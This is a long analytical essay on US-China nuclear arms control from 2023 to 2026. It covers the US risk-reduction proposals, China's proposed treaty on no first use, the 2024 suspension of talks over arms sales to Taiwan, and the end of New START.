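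The State Department sought transparency from one side, which it called "PRC nuclear transparency". The Chinese ministry did not use the word. It mentioned mutual trust twice, once as a reason for both sides to keep in contact and once among the points China had stressed. There, "strategic mutual trust" came after respect for each other's sovereignty, security and development interests. When Chinese diplomats speak of sovereignty to Americans, they usually mean Taiwan above all. According to Gupta, Xi told Biden nine days later that US export controls were depriving the Chinese people of their right to development. On this reading, the United States would have to change its conduct on Taiwan and technology before China could trust it enough to say more about its weapons.

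Stewart took nearly the opposite view. She told Kimball and Giacomo that "we see transparency as stabilizing", and that the United States tried to be most open with the governments it trusted least. She said China had acknowledged a "trust deficit", and that answering each other's questions was the way to reduce it. The two governments could therefore agree that they lacked trust but disagree about who should do what about it. American and Chinese experts had been having the same argument in Beijing and Hawaii since 2004.

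Biden and Xi met on 15 November in Woodside, California. They agreed to continue working-level consultations on several subjects, including arms control and non-proliferation. They also agreed to resume military contacts, which China had cut after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. The two countries' top generals spoke by video on 21 December, and defence officials met at the Pentagon on 8 and 9 January 2024.

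*China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* (Kuramitsu, 2024) reports that Stewart told a working group on nuclear weapons on 8 February that "we didn't see much substantive progress from this first engagement" on arms control. She thought it unrealistic to have expected more from a first meeting after so many years. That was a fair defence, but it meant that a second meeting would be the real test of whether the talks could make progress, and China had still not agreed to one.

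### What the United States proposed

At the November meeting, the United States proposed notice of missile launches, a crisis hotline and "space deconfliction". US officials described these proposals to Liang and Kuramitsu for *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (2024). All three were risk reduction measures, which would make an accidental or mistaken war less likely without limiting any weapon. This was the first time since 2019 that Washington is known to have given Beijing specific measures in writing.

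Launch notification was the best-defined proposal because models already existed. In a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of any strategic ballistic missile test, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. A similar agreement with the United States would have required China to reveal roughly those three facts about each test, but nothing about how many missiles it had, where it kept them or how many warheads they carried.

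The United States would have learned of most launches anyway, since its satellites detect the heat of a rising rocket. With notice, it would also have known in advance that a launch was a test, which matters most in a crisis, when American officers might have minutes to decide what they were looking at. Giving notice would have had a drawback for China, because it makes it easier to position ships and aircraft to record a flight, and a country that guards the performance of its missiles might not want to help. But China already has a launch-notice agreement with Russia, as both Sullivan and Stewart pointed out, so it has no objection in principle to telling another nuclear power about its tests. Its objection must have been to telling the United States, or to doing so at that moment.

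These notices have also been unusually durable. In June 2023, after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the United States stopped sending Russia the day-to-day notifications the treaty required. Sullivan said the United States would still announce its ballistic missile launches and major strategic exercises.

A crisis hotline would have required even less disclosure. China would have had to decide who would answer and what that person could say, without describing any weapons. The difficulty was that China might not answer in a crisis. It had twice cut contact in recent years to express displeasure, after Pelosi's visit and after the balloon, and a hotline would be needed at such times. Gupta notes that the two countries had no high-level crisis channel run by civilians. At Woodside, Biden said Xi had agreed that if either of them called, the other would answer. This personal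 promise was weaker than a staffed line with agreed procedures, but it was more than the officials had achieved.

US officials said least about the proposal for deconfliction in space. Deconfliction normally means telling another operator about planned movements so that objects do not collide and neither side mistakes a close approach for an attack. Some satellites warn of incoming missiles, so a government that thought someone was interfering with them might fear an imminent nuclear attack. China would probably have had to disclose some of its satellite plans. Other countries can track orbits from the ground but cannot see what an operator intends to do next.

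None of the three measures concerned the size of China's stockpile, the subject Beijing had most consistently refused to discuss. But American officials were publicly asking for much more at the same time. Sullivan wanted China to disclose the size and scope of its forces, and the P5 to be open about nuclear policy, doctrine and budgets. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, called on China to stop producing fissile material for weapons, and said it was the only one of the five that had not declared a halt. The State Department's statement on the November meeting put "increased PRC nuclear transparency" before practical measures.

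Sullivan had also said publicly that launch notices among the P5 could "build momentum toward further measures". The Americans wanted to begin with something easy so that more could follow, but Chinese officials who feared that each disclosure would lead to a request for another had reason not to begin at all. The Americans might have done better to present launch notices as an end in themselves, though there is no evidence that China would then have accepted them.

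### Whether China replied

American officials said China did not give a substantive answer. On 4 April 2024 Stewart said the ideas were on the table but had "not been taken up by China". On 1 May a US official said China had declined a second meeting and had not responded substantively (Hammer, 2024, *China declines to meet with US on nuclear arms control*). At a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on 15 May, published as *The Future of Arms Control and Deterrence* (2025), Jenkins said the United States had given China a paper in November and "the ball is in their court". Senator James Risch, the committee's senior Republican, asked whether she had heard anything since. "No, we have not heard anything," she said.

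Her prepared statement said, more carefully, that China had provided no "substantive response", which does not rule out a polite acknowledgement or an informal remark. Jenkins had spoken to Chinese officials several times on the margins of other meetings. All of this evidence comes from the American side, and it warrants some caution because Ford and Fu gave conflicting accounts in 2020. But three American officials gave much the same account over six weeks, and the meeting that would have contradicted them did not take place.

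China was still talking to the United States that spring. On 14 May officials from the two countries met in Geneva to discuss the risks of AI, and on 31 May their defence ministers met in Singapore, where US officials said nuclear weapons were on the agenda. Yet China would not fix a date for further arms control consultations, even though Xi had endorsed them in person, relations had improved and other channels had reopened. The theory that trust must start with the leaders does not explain this very well.

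Risch concluded that asking was itself harmful. He accused the administration of "begging China to engage in talks" and thought this signaled to adversaries that America wanted arms control badly enough to sacrifice its own security. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, answered that it would be foolhardy in a nuclear age to give up on dialogue, even if little could realistically be achieved in the short term. The three proposals are a poor example of what Risch feared, because they would have applied to both sides and required almost nothing of the United States, which already exchanged launch notices with Russia.

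### China's treaty on no first use

China's own proposal was that the P5 promise one another never to use nuclear weapons first. It had sent the other four a draft treaty in 1994, and Fu had suggested one again in August 2020. Liang (2024), in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, dates the latest version of the call to a meeting on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 2023, three months before Sun went to Washington. Chinese diplomats repeated it at the UN in October, at the Conference on Disarmament in February 2024, where Sun presented it, and in the Security Council on 18 March.

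Jenkins nevertheless told the Senate committee in May that "this was really the first time we had heard that from them". She may have meant that China had never raised it directly with the United States, which would fit Stewart's recollection that Sun brought no proposals in November. If so, China left its main idea out of the one bilateral meeting where it could have pressed it, and raised it instead in forums with many other governments present.

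The fullest text is the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024), a working paper that China submitted in July 2024 to states preparing the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It invites the P5 to conclude a treaty or, failing that, to issue a political statement, and offers some draft elements:

- Each party promises the others that it will never use nuclear weapons against them first, whatever happens.
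- Each party supports the early conclusion of a separate treaty against using or threatening to use nuclear weapons on states and regions that have none.
- A party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.
- The treaty has no end date, and no party may attach reservations to it.

The withdrawal clause follows the wording of the Non-Proliferation Treaty but omits its requirement of three months' notice, so a government could leave the proposed treaty on the day it decided to break it. China may have meant to settle such details later, since it offered the elements only as a basis for discussion. The elements also contain no inspections, data exchange or body to hear complaints, so China could have signed without revealing anything.

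In the working paper, China argues that mutual pledges would build trust, help avoid an arms race and reduce the role of nuclear weapons, and so help carry out the disarmament article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The reasoning is sound to a point, because a government confident that nobody will strike first has less need to launch on warning or to build extra weapons in case a surprise attack destroys some. China could also claim wide support, citing the UN secretary-general, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the African Union, among others. But all these benefits depend on each government believing the others' promises, and the draft contained nothing to help it do so.

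### The American objections

In her April interview, Stewart said she had many questions about the proposal, but that "we would engage" if China wanted to discuss them. The Diplomat's *Is the US Finally Taking China's NFU Seriously?* (2024) read this as the first sign of American openness to the proposal. Jenkins was less open on 15 May, which may have left Beijing unsure of the US position. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who favoured talking to China about the idea, asked her whether she had ruled that out. She said officials would have to think about it, and then that "we are not, at this point, entertaining the idea".

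Stewart and Jenkins both doubted that China's pledge never to strike first matched what it was building. Stewart asked how the pledge fitted with a rapid build-up. She also asked about launch on warning, the ability to fire before incoming missiles land. By her account, China had said in 2019 that it did not need this ability, which would be inconsistent with its policy. In a written answer after the hearing, Jenkins agreed with the Pentagon that Chinese strategy probably includes considering a nuclear strike in reply to certain non-nuclear attacks, or if defeat in a conventional war over Taiwan threatened Communist Party rule. If that assessment is right, the pledge has exceptions that China does not admit to.

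Mount (2024), however, points out in *No First Use Can Still Help to Reduce US-China Nuclear Risks* that China's habit of storing warheads apart from its missiles helped show that its no-first-use policy was real, because it made the weapons easier to destroy. Many of China's mobile missile units, he writes, still work this way from day to day. But China can change how it stores warheads far more quickly than it can build them, and outsiders might not notice at once.

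One objection to a promise of no first use is that nobody can verify it, because inspectors can count the warheads on a missile but cannot check a decision that a leader has not yet made. Stewart told Kimball and Giacomo that the United States wanted to be able to ensure compliance before making something legally binding. She criticised a treaty on space weapons that Russia and China had long promoted because it lacked any means of verification. China's draft on no first use also lacks one.

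The United States accepts and even requests promises that are hard to verify, which weakens this objection. In January 2022 it joined China, Russia, Britain and France in declaring that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and that none of them targeted its weapons at another, which nobody can readily check. In 2024 American officials were urging China and Russia to promise that humans, not AI, would always control the use of nuclear weapons, which is at least as hard to verify. China had also offered to accept a political statement instead of a treaty. The lack of verification is a good reason not to rely on a Chinese pledge, but it does not by itself explain why the United States would not discuss one.

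America's alliances explain more of its reluctance to accept the proposed no-first-use treaty. The United States has promised to defend Japan, South Korea and other allies, and does not rule out using nuclear weapons first to do so, a policy known as extended deterrence. If China attacked Japan with conventional missiles, the treaty would bar the United States from responding with nuclear weapons unless China had used them first, and China would know that when it planned the attack. As a candidate, Biden said that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons should be to deter a nuclear attack on the United States or its allies, but he did not adopt that policy in office. His administration's 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* concluded that a no-first-use policy carried an unacceptable risk because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic-level damage to the United States and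 its allies, some of whom were especially vulnerable.

The value of the option to use nuclear weapons first is debatable. To use it, an American president would have to start a nuclear war with a country that could destroy American cities in return, and Chinese planners may not think that likely. But allies' fears also matter. At the hearing, Risch said East Asian allies were anxious about China's growing arsenal, and Jenkins described steps to reassure South Korea, including a visit by a nuclear-armed submarine. A no-first-use treaty with Beijing would have undone some of that work and might have encouraged an ally to consider nuclear weapons of its own.

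China did not offer the United States a solution to this problem. In a statement of 29 July 2024, published by China's mission in Geneva (2025), Chinese diplomats described a smaller role for nuclear weapons in "national and collective security policies" as one of the benefits of no first use. "Collective security policies" here means alliances, so Beijing intended the treaty to have the effect that Washington saw as its main drawback. *Why 'extended deterrence' should be abolished* (2024), a commentary published the same day in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, makes the point in its headline, though it is not an official reply. China's working paper came out three months after Stewart had asked her questions in public. It repeats that China's weapons are for self-defence but does not mention the build-up, launch on warning or verification.

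### Each side's own habits

Each government was asking the other to adopt one of its own existing practices. The United States had exchanged launch notices with Moscow for 35 years, and China had promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first. Neither would have had to change much if the other had accepted its proposal, and each had good reason to expect a refusal. In his June 2023 speech, five months before Stewart proposed launch notices to Sun, Sullivan had complained that China declined to provide them. China had been waiting since 1994 for the United States to agree to no first use.

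Launch notices would have required China only to share a little information, whereas a no-first-use treaty would have required the United States to give up a military option that its allies relied on, though no information. An even exchange of one for the other was never likely. The three American measures also left out missile defence, which Fu had said in 2020 that China would insist on discussing in any bilateral dialogue.

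The two governments could still have put both sides' proposals on one agenda. Stewart suggested this in April 2024, when she said that a conversation about no first use should also cover the American risk-reduction proposals. A joint agenda would have committed neither government to anything, and it would have let China argue for an idea it had promoted for thirty years and the United States ask about China's build-up. Each side created some of the obstacles. Jenkins withdrew the American half of the offer six weeks later, and China wanted to discuss its proposed treaty among the P5, where the United States would have had two allies but officials seldom met and published little. A joint agenda also needed a second meeting, and China had not agreed to one by July 2024, when it suspended the consultations over US arms sales to Taiwan.

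## The suspension of July 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan

On 17 July 2024, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that China would "hold off discussion" with the United States about another round of consultations on arms control and non-proliferation. He blamed the United States for continuing to sell arms to Taiwan "over the past weeks and months" despite China's protests, and for other acts, which he did not specify, that had harmed China's core interests and mutual trust. He said these actions had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for the consultations (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024).

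China suspended only discussions about whether to hold a second consultation. AFP's *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024) reported that China had suspended "negotiations", but the two governments had held just one consultation, eight months earlier, and had no date for another. Lin said that China was ready to "maintain communication" on international arms control if the United States respected its core interests and created "necessary conditions for dialogue and exchange". He did not say which arms sales would have to stop, or for how long, so American officials could not have known when they had met the condition.

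Lin was answering a question from China News Service, a state-run agency, and the ministry very likely knew the question in advance. The reporter asked about American complaints that China had declined a second round of talks and had not responded substantively to US proposals. Lin gave a reason for declining but did not mention the proposals.

China had turned down a second meeting well before July. A White House official publicly urged Beijing to respond in January 2024, and on 1 May a US official said that China had refused. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists the arms sales that Washington announced in this period: $300 million in December 2023, $75 million in February, $300 million on 5 June and $360 million on 18 June. The two June sales, of aircraft parts and of drones and loitering munitions, made up almost two-thirds of the total, but they came too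 late to explain the refusal reported on 1 May. Only the two earlier sales, both of military electronics, and a US law passed in April to finance arms for Taiwan could have contributed to it.

### The American reply

Matthew Miller, the US State Department spokesman, called the decision "unfortunate" the same day. He said China had "chosen to follow Russia's lead" in asserting that arms control "can't proceed when there are other challenges in the bilateral relationship", according to AFP's *US regrets China decision to suspend arms talks* (2024). He thought this undermined strategic stability and increased the risk of an arms race. He said the United States remained open to concrete risk-reduction measures, but he offered no change in the arms sales.

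The comparison with Russia was fair up to a point, since Moscow had rejected nuclear talks seven months earlier over American support for Ukraine. But the United States had also broken off its strategic stability dialogue with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). It could reasonably defend that decision because invading a country is far graver than selling arms to one, but it could not also claim that it always kept nuclear talks separate from other disputes. China also did not need Russia's example, because it had been cutting off arms control talks over Taiwan since the early 1990s.

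### Why Beijing objects to the sales

China claims Taiwan as part of its territory, though the People's Republic has never governed it, and reserves the right to take it by force. The Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026) describes China's military modernisation as focused mainly on the ability to annex the island. The missiles, mines and aircraft that the United States sells to Taiwan would increase China's losses in an invasion or blockade. The sales also bring training and maintenance contracts that tie the American and Taiwanese militaries together for years, and they encourage people in Taiwan to think that the United States might fight for them. Chinese leaders have told their American counterparts that Taiwan is "the first red line that cannot be crossed" in the relationship.

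There is also a legal argument. When the United States recognised the government in Beijing in 1979, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which makes it US policy to provide Taiwan with the arms it needs to defend itself. In a joint communiqué with China on 17 August 1982, the United States said that it did not seek a long-term policy of arms sales to Taiwan and intended to reduce them gradually. *Taiwan* (Kan, 2014) lists the communiqué among the elements of US policy, together with the Six Assurances that President Ronald Reagan gave Taiwan the same year. Reagan said, among other things, that he had not set a date for ending the sales or agreed to consult Beijing about them.

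Two days before he announced the suspension, Lin said that the sales violated the 1982 communiqué in particular (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 15, 2024*, 2024). He was explaining sanctions that China had imposed on 12 July on six American arms companies and five of their executives. The United States has long answered that its promise to reduce the sales depended on China seeking a peaceful settlement. Both governments can cite the communiqué because it is ambiguous, but after four decades and tens of billions of dollars in sales, it is easy to see why Beijing feels cheated.

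### Earlier suspensions over Taiwan

In September 1992 President George H. W. Bush agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters. China then stopped attending talks with the United States, Russia, Britain and France on limiting arms exports to the Middle East. In 1995, after Washington let Taiwan's president visit his old university in the United States, China put off consultations on missile exports and on nuclear energy.

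The October 2008 sale, worth more than $6 billion, ended the exchange of nuclear experts between the two defence ministries. Beijing also called off visits by senior officers and port calls by warships, and postponed meetings on stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Defence officials were meeting again by February 2009.

The closest precedent for July 2024 came in January 2010, when the Obama administration announced an arms sale to Taiwan worth more than $6 billion. China halted some military exchanges and postponed a consultation between deputy ministers on strategic security, arms control and non-proliferation. But President Hu Jintao went to Washington that April for a summit on nuclear security, and the consultations later resumed.

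China made its broadest cut to dialogue and cooperation with the United States in August 2022, in response to Nancy Pelosi's official visit to Taiwan rather than an arms sale. It cancelled a planned call between regional military commanders, annual talks on defence policy and meetings on safety at sea, and suspended talks on climate change and cooperation against drugs and other crime. The two countries were not holding bilateral nuclear talks at the time.

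These cases make it likely that Beijing meant what it said in 2024, because it had behaved this way for thirty years and had usually lost something by it. But most arms sales did not lead to such a suspension. The United States announced sales worth about $1.8 billion in December 2015, and Chinese officials attended a round of the Strategic Security Dialogue the following month. China did not impose a comparable suspension after sales of $1.4 billion in 2017 or more than $10 billion in 2019. It had increasingly turned to sanctions on the companies involved, which do little harm to firms that sell almost nothing to China. When China broke off arms control talks in 2024, it returned to an older practice, but over sales of about $1 billion, much smaller than those of 1992, 2008 or 2010.

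### Arms sales and talks side by side

If the sales determined whether China would discuss nuclear weapons, China should have been more willing to talk when the sales were small. The sums below are for proposed sales that the US government notified to Congress. The total for 2020 comes from Business Recorder's *US arms sales to Taiwan in 2020 total $5bn amid China tensions* (2020). The totals for 2021 to September 2024 are based on Liang's dates and on *USTBC President Follow-up Comments Examining Data on Taiwan Arms Sales* (2024) from the US-Taiwan Business Council, a trade association that wants more sales. For 2019, the Taiwan Security Monitor (2025), a university research project, gives the price of a tank sale, and the Cato Institute (2024) gives the price of an F-16 sale.

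| Period | Arms sales notified | China and nuclear talks with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | More than $10 billion, including $8 billion for F-16s and $2 billion for tanks | Refuses trilateral talks from May; Fu Cong meets Christopher Ford in July |
| 2020 | $5.1 billion | Refuses trilateral talks; the two sides fail to agree on how to meet bilaterally |
| 2021 | $0.75 billion | In November, by the US account, Xi agrees to look at starting discussions |
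| 2022 | $2.1 billion | No arms control meeting |
| January to 6 November 2023 | $1.6 billion | Agrees to a consultation and holds it |
| 7 November 2023 to 17 July 2024 | $1.0 billion | Declines a second meeting, then suspends discussion of one |
| 18 July to December 2024 | At least $2.2 billion, most of it in October | No consultation; gives notice of a missile test in September |
| 2025 | More than $11.1 billion, nearly all on 17 December | Refuses trilateral talks again in August |
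| January to November 2026 | None by the end of October; a $14 billion package on hold | Quiet contacts about alleged nuclear tests; agrees on 19 November to a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks |

China seems to have been more willing to talk when US arms sales to Taiwan were smaller. It refused in 2019 and 2020, when sales were large, agreed to a consultation in 2023, when they were fairly small, and agreed to a dialogue in 2026, when there were no new ones. By the trade association's count, the first Trump administration notified Congress of $18.3 billion in sales over four years, against $5.7 billion under Biden up to September 2024. But Trump also asked China for far more than Biden did, and the Chinese officials who refused him mostly objected to the size of the American and Russian arsenals, as they would have even if the United States had sold Taiwan nothing.

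The pattern does not hold around the suspension. The United States notified about $150 million of sales a month in the ten months before the November 2023 consultation, and about $125 million a month between the consultation and Lin's statement. In August 2023 it had announced a sale of $500 million in sensors for Taiwan's F-16s and, according to Liang, had for the first time helped Taiwan buy arms through a military aid programme normally reserved for sovereign states. Sun Xiaobo still went to Washington for the consultation ten weeks later.

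Rupert Hammond-Chambers, the trade association's president, complained in September 2024 that support for modernising Taiwan's forces was at its lowest since 2001, except during a freeze on sales under Obama. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but his figures show sales declining from 2022, which makes it hard to argue that rising sales ended the talks.

Dollar amounts are an imperfect measure of what offends Beijing. A notification only permits a sale and does not always lead to a contract, and some kinds of support matter more politically than their price suggests. In April 2024 Congress provided $2 billion in military financing for Taiwan, compared with $80 million the previous August. In May Taiwan inaugurated a new president, Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing calls a separatist, and China responded with large military exercises. Lin may have had some of this in mind when he spoke of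 other American acts. But the financing became law only a week before the US official said that China had declined to meet, and Lai took office nearly three weeks after the official's statement.

Pauses in arms sales to Taiwan were evidently not enough to make China talk about its nuclear weapons. The Obama administration did not notify Congress of any sales to Taiwan between late 2011 and December 2015. During that pause, in 2014, Frank Rose went to Nanjing to offer China talks on strategic stability, and the Party leadership turned the offer down. China also refused trilateral talks during another pause, from January to mid-November 2025, in Trump's second term.

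### What continued after July 2024

China kept its other contacts with the United States. In late August 2024 Jake Sullivan went to Beijing and met General Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. In September the American commander in the Pacific spoke by video with his counterpart in southern China. China had cancelled this kind of call over Pelosi's visit, but now allowed it while refusing a meeting of arms control diplomats. China also took its turn that August as coordinator of the P5 process, where it still met American officials.

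On 25 September, ten weeks after suspending the discussions, China fired an intercontinental ballistic missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific, its first such test over that ocean since 1980. It chose to give the United States some notice beforehand. The United States had proposed that both countries do this for every launch. The Pentagon welcomed the notice as a step in the right direction and said it would like a regular arrangement. Japan said it had received no notice.

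The notice served China's own interest by reducing the risk that an American officer would mistake the test for an attack. It did not commit China to anything in future or require Chinese diplomats to face questions about the arsenal. The Taiwan dispute evidently did not stop Beijing from taking a precaution it considered useful.

In October Washington announced the sale of air defence missiles for $1.16 billion and radars for $828 million (O'Connor, Brown and Bell, 2026, *Taiwan Arms Sale Backlog, October 2026 Update*). These sales were worth nearly twice as much as all those between the November 2023 consultation and the suspension. Three weeks later Xi met Biden in Lima, where they agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Days after that, China's defence minister, Dong Jun, refused to meet his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin, at a conference in Laos,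 and his ministry blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. So the sales gave China a reason, or at least an excuse, to refuse a meeting of defence ministers, but they did not stop Xi from agreeing to a statement on nuclear weapons.

### Cause or occasion

China may have suspended the talks because of the arms sales to Taiwan, in which case it would have met again if the United States had shown restraint. Or Beijing may have already disliked the talks and used the sales as a respectable reason to end them.

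The precedents are the best evidence that the arms sales caused the suspension, particularly that of 2010, when China postponed much the same kind of consultation for the same stated reason. China had also imposed sanctions over the sales five days before Lin spoke, which suggests that its anger was real and not an excuse made up for the announcement. Beijing continued to demand that the sales stop. According to O'Connor and colleagues, Kyodo News reported in September 2026 that China had threatened to cancel a summit in Washington if Trump approved new sales.

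The order of events counts against this reading. China had declined a second meeting before most of the sales took place, and gave its reason publicly only after American officials had complained for weeks. Citing Taiwan let China blame Washington. The November consultation had also been uncomfortable for China, because its diplomats could not answer many of the American questions and would have faced them again at a second meeting. Breaking off the talks let them avoid those questions, and China lost little by it because the United States wanted the talks more.

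That imbalance also allows for an explanation between the two, that China may have withheld a meeting it did not much want in the hope of getting something it wanted a great deal. Its complaint about Taiwan would then be sincere, but not its main reason for avoiding talks. The arms sales probably explain the timing and wording of Lin's July announcement of the suspension, but China's reluctance to discuss its arsenal was older and better explains why there was no second meeting.

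The suspension failed to reduce the sales under Biden, but two years later China had a more receptive president in Trump. His administration had notified Congress on 17 December 2025 of eight sales worth $11.1 billion, the largest set ever and almost twice Biden's total up to September 2024. China condemned them, but Xi still received Trump in Beijing five months later. Trump then said that they had discussed arms sales "at great length" and that he was holding a further $14 billion package "in abeyance". According to the Congressional Research Service, he called it "a very good negotiating chip". Reagan had assured Taiwan that he had not agreed to consult Beijing about such sales, but Trump had come close to consulting Xi about them.

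The package was still on hold on 19 November 2026, when Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin agreed to the dialogue on nuclear risks. That day, Xi told Trump that the United States must "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan, according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026). The remark sounds like approval of the delay and a warning against ending it, which fits the view that arms sales had been the obstacle all along.

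But Trump may not have been holding the package back to please Xi. Some analysts and US officials attributed the delay to shortages of missiles, which American forces were using in a war with Iran. Older orders also went ahead. Wu and Lai (2026) report in *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* that Taiwan received its first two new F-16s in October and three more in November. Lin had complained in 2024 about arms sales in general, but the arrival of these fighters, from the $8 billion sale of 2019, did not keep Xi from agreeing to the dialogue.

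O'Connor and colleagues do not expect Trump to approve the package before early 2027. If he approves it after the dialogue has begun and China keeps attending, it will be hard to believe that $1 billion of sales stopped the consultations in 2024. A Chinese walkout would be less conclusive, because Beijing might leave out of anger over Taiwan or because the questions had become difficult again.

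## China's answers as New START ended, 2025–2026

Donald Trump revived the idea of three-way nuclear talks in a speech to the World Economic Forum in January 2025, in the first week of his second term. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, urged him to follow up with Russia "and separately with China", according to IDN-InDepthNews' *President Trump's Interest in Denuclearization with Russia and China Greeted*. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US team that negotiated New START, also wanted parallel talks. She wrote in Stanford FSI's *Arms Control Is Not Dead Yet* that Trump had mentioned controlling nuclear weapons nearly every week since taking office.

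Trump called his aim "denuclearization", which usually means getting rid of nuclear weapons, but he used the word loosely. On 25 August 2025 he told reporters that it was "a big aim", then that "we can't let nuclear weapons proliferate", which is about keeping them from countries that have none. He also said Russia was willing and "I think China is going to be willing to do it too", according to USAfrica's *China rejects U.S. push to join nuclear talks with Russia* (2025).

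Two days later a Russian reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry whether China would join. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson, said it was "neither reasonable nor realistic" to ask (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on August 27, 2025*, 2025). He repeated that China's force was far smaller than America's, and added that the two countries' nuclear policies and security environments were "completely different". American cuts would not remove the difference in policies and security environments, so if Guo meant it as a separate reason, China could keep refusing even after the United States made cuts.

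Guo also said that "the country sitting on the world's biggest nuclear arsenal" should cut it drastically. He seems to have meant the United States, though SIPRI estimates that Russia has about 700 more usable warheads. In 2019 and 2020, Chinese officials had asked both countries to make cuts first.

### The white paper of November 2025

On 27 November 2025, China's State Council Information Office set out the government's position at length in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. It was China's first white paper on arms control since 2005. Its chapter on nuclear weapons does not mention the three large fields of missile silos whose construction became public in 2021.

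China kept to its 2020 position that the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals should cut first. It wanted those cuts to be legally binding, which requires a treaty, and New START, the only treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, had ten weeks left. China said all nuclear-weapon states should join multilateral negotiations "when conditions are ripe".

China did not define those conditions. Fu Cong's 2020 condition, that the United States come down to China's level, was unrealistic, but it at least described what the United States would have to do. The white paper's wording would let China reply that conditions were not ripe even if the United States cut its arsenal by half.

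In the white paper's passage on transparency, China argues that each country should decide for itself what to disclose, according to its own circumstances, and that "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance". It calls its own no-first-use policy the most practical measure of transparency. By this definition, China has been transparent since it adopted that policy in 1964, even though it has never published the size of its stockpile and does not do so in the white paper. In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, Rust (2025) wrote that more detailed transparency "was never likely".

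China did disclose a little about its plans in the white paper, saying it was improving early warning, command and control, "rapid response", and its weapons' survivability and ability to penetrate missile defences. Early warning and rapid response are requirements for launch on warning, and the white paper does not answer Mallory Stewart's question of how launch on warning fits with no first use. China again promised not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances" and asked the P5 for a treaty or political statement with the same commitment.

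China accepts foreign inspectors in other fields. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it says no other member has received more. It also supports a verification system for the ban on biological weapons and an internationally verifiable ban on producing fissile material for bombs. These arrangements apply, or would apply, the same rules to many countries, and international bodies send the chemical inspectors. An agreement modeled on New START would bring American officers to Chinese missile bases, which is much harder for Beijing to accept.

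China responded more sharply on risk reduction, the subject of the US proposals of November 2023. It argued that no risk-reduction measures suit every nuclear-armed state, and it condemned the "hypocritical approach" of creating crises while calling for lower risks. But it also took credit for such measures, citing its launch-notification agreement with Russia and the notice it gave before its Pacific missile test in September 2024.

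Despite that notice, the United States and other countries complained at the Conference on Disarmament on 11 August 2026 that recent missile tests in the Pacific had not followed "standard practices" on advance notice. A Chinese spokesperson answered that the complaint was purely political, according to People's Daily's *China urges relevant countries to stop abusing multilateral arms control mechanisms* (2026). A country that gives notice voluntarily can decide how much to give and to whom.

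Missile defence takes up more of the white paper than one might expect. China urged "a certain country", meaning the United States, to stop developing Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system, and to stop stationing medium-range missiles in Asia. China had long been concerned about US missile defence, but Golden Dome is a much bigger project than earlier systems.

### Putin's offer and the end of New START

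The United States and Russia had used New START's only permitted extension in 2021, so the treaty had to end on 5 February 2026. On 22 September 2025 Vladimir Putin proposed that both countries informally keep to its central limits for another year, but his offer would not have brought back inspections.

Trump at first called the proposal a "good idea". But *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 4 February the Russian Foreign Ministry said the United States had still not formally answered. The Kremlin's spokesman confirmed reports that American and Russian representatives had discussed a six-month understanding in Abu Dhabi, but American officials did not. On the day the treaty expired, Trump wrote on social media that experts should work instead on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". In *Statement by the Secretary-General* (2026), UN Secretary-General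 António Guterres noted that the two largest arsenals had no binding limits for the first time in more than half a century.

Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told parliament on 11 February that Russia would keep to New START's limits for as long as the United States did. Because the treaty had expired, each government was now relying on the other's restraint.

### Rubio's case for including China

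On 4 February, Secretary of State Marco Rubio explained the refusal by saying that true arms control in this century was impossible without China because of its "vast and rapidly growing" stockpile (quoted in Kimball 2026, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*). Trump had been less strict four weeks earlier, telling The New York Times that it would be appropriate to include the Chinese, "but I would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese".

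Rubio made the full argument in *The Next Era of Nuclear Arms Control*, an essay he published the day after the treaty expired. He wrote that Russia had stopped implementing New START in 2023, so continuing it would have bound only the United States. He also argued that the United States could soon face two nuclear "peers" instead of one. He wrote that China's stockpile had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 and was on course to pass 1,000 by 2030.

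Rubio started from the Pentagon's 2020 estimate, which was probably too low and so exaggerates the growth of China's arsenal. By his figures the arsenal almost tripled, but by SIPRI's it nearly doubled. Calling China a "peer" is also generous, since 1,000 warheads would be a little over a quarter of the current American stockpile.

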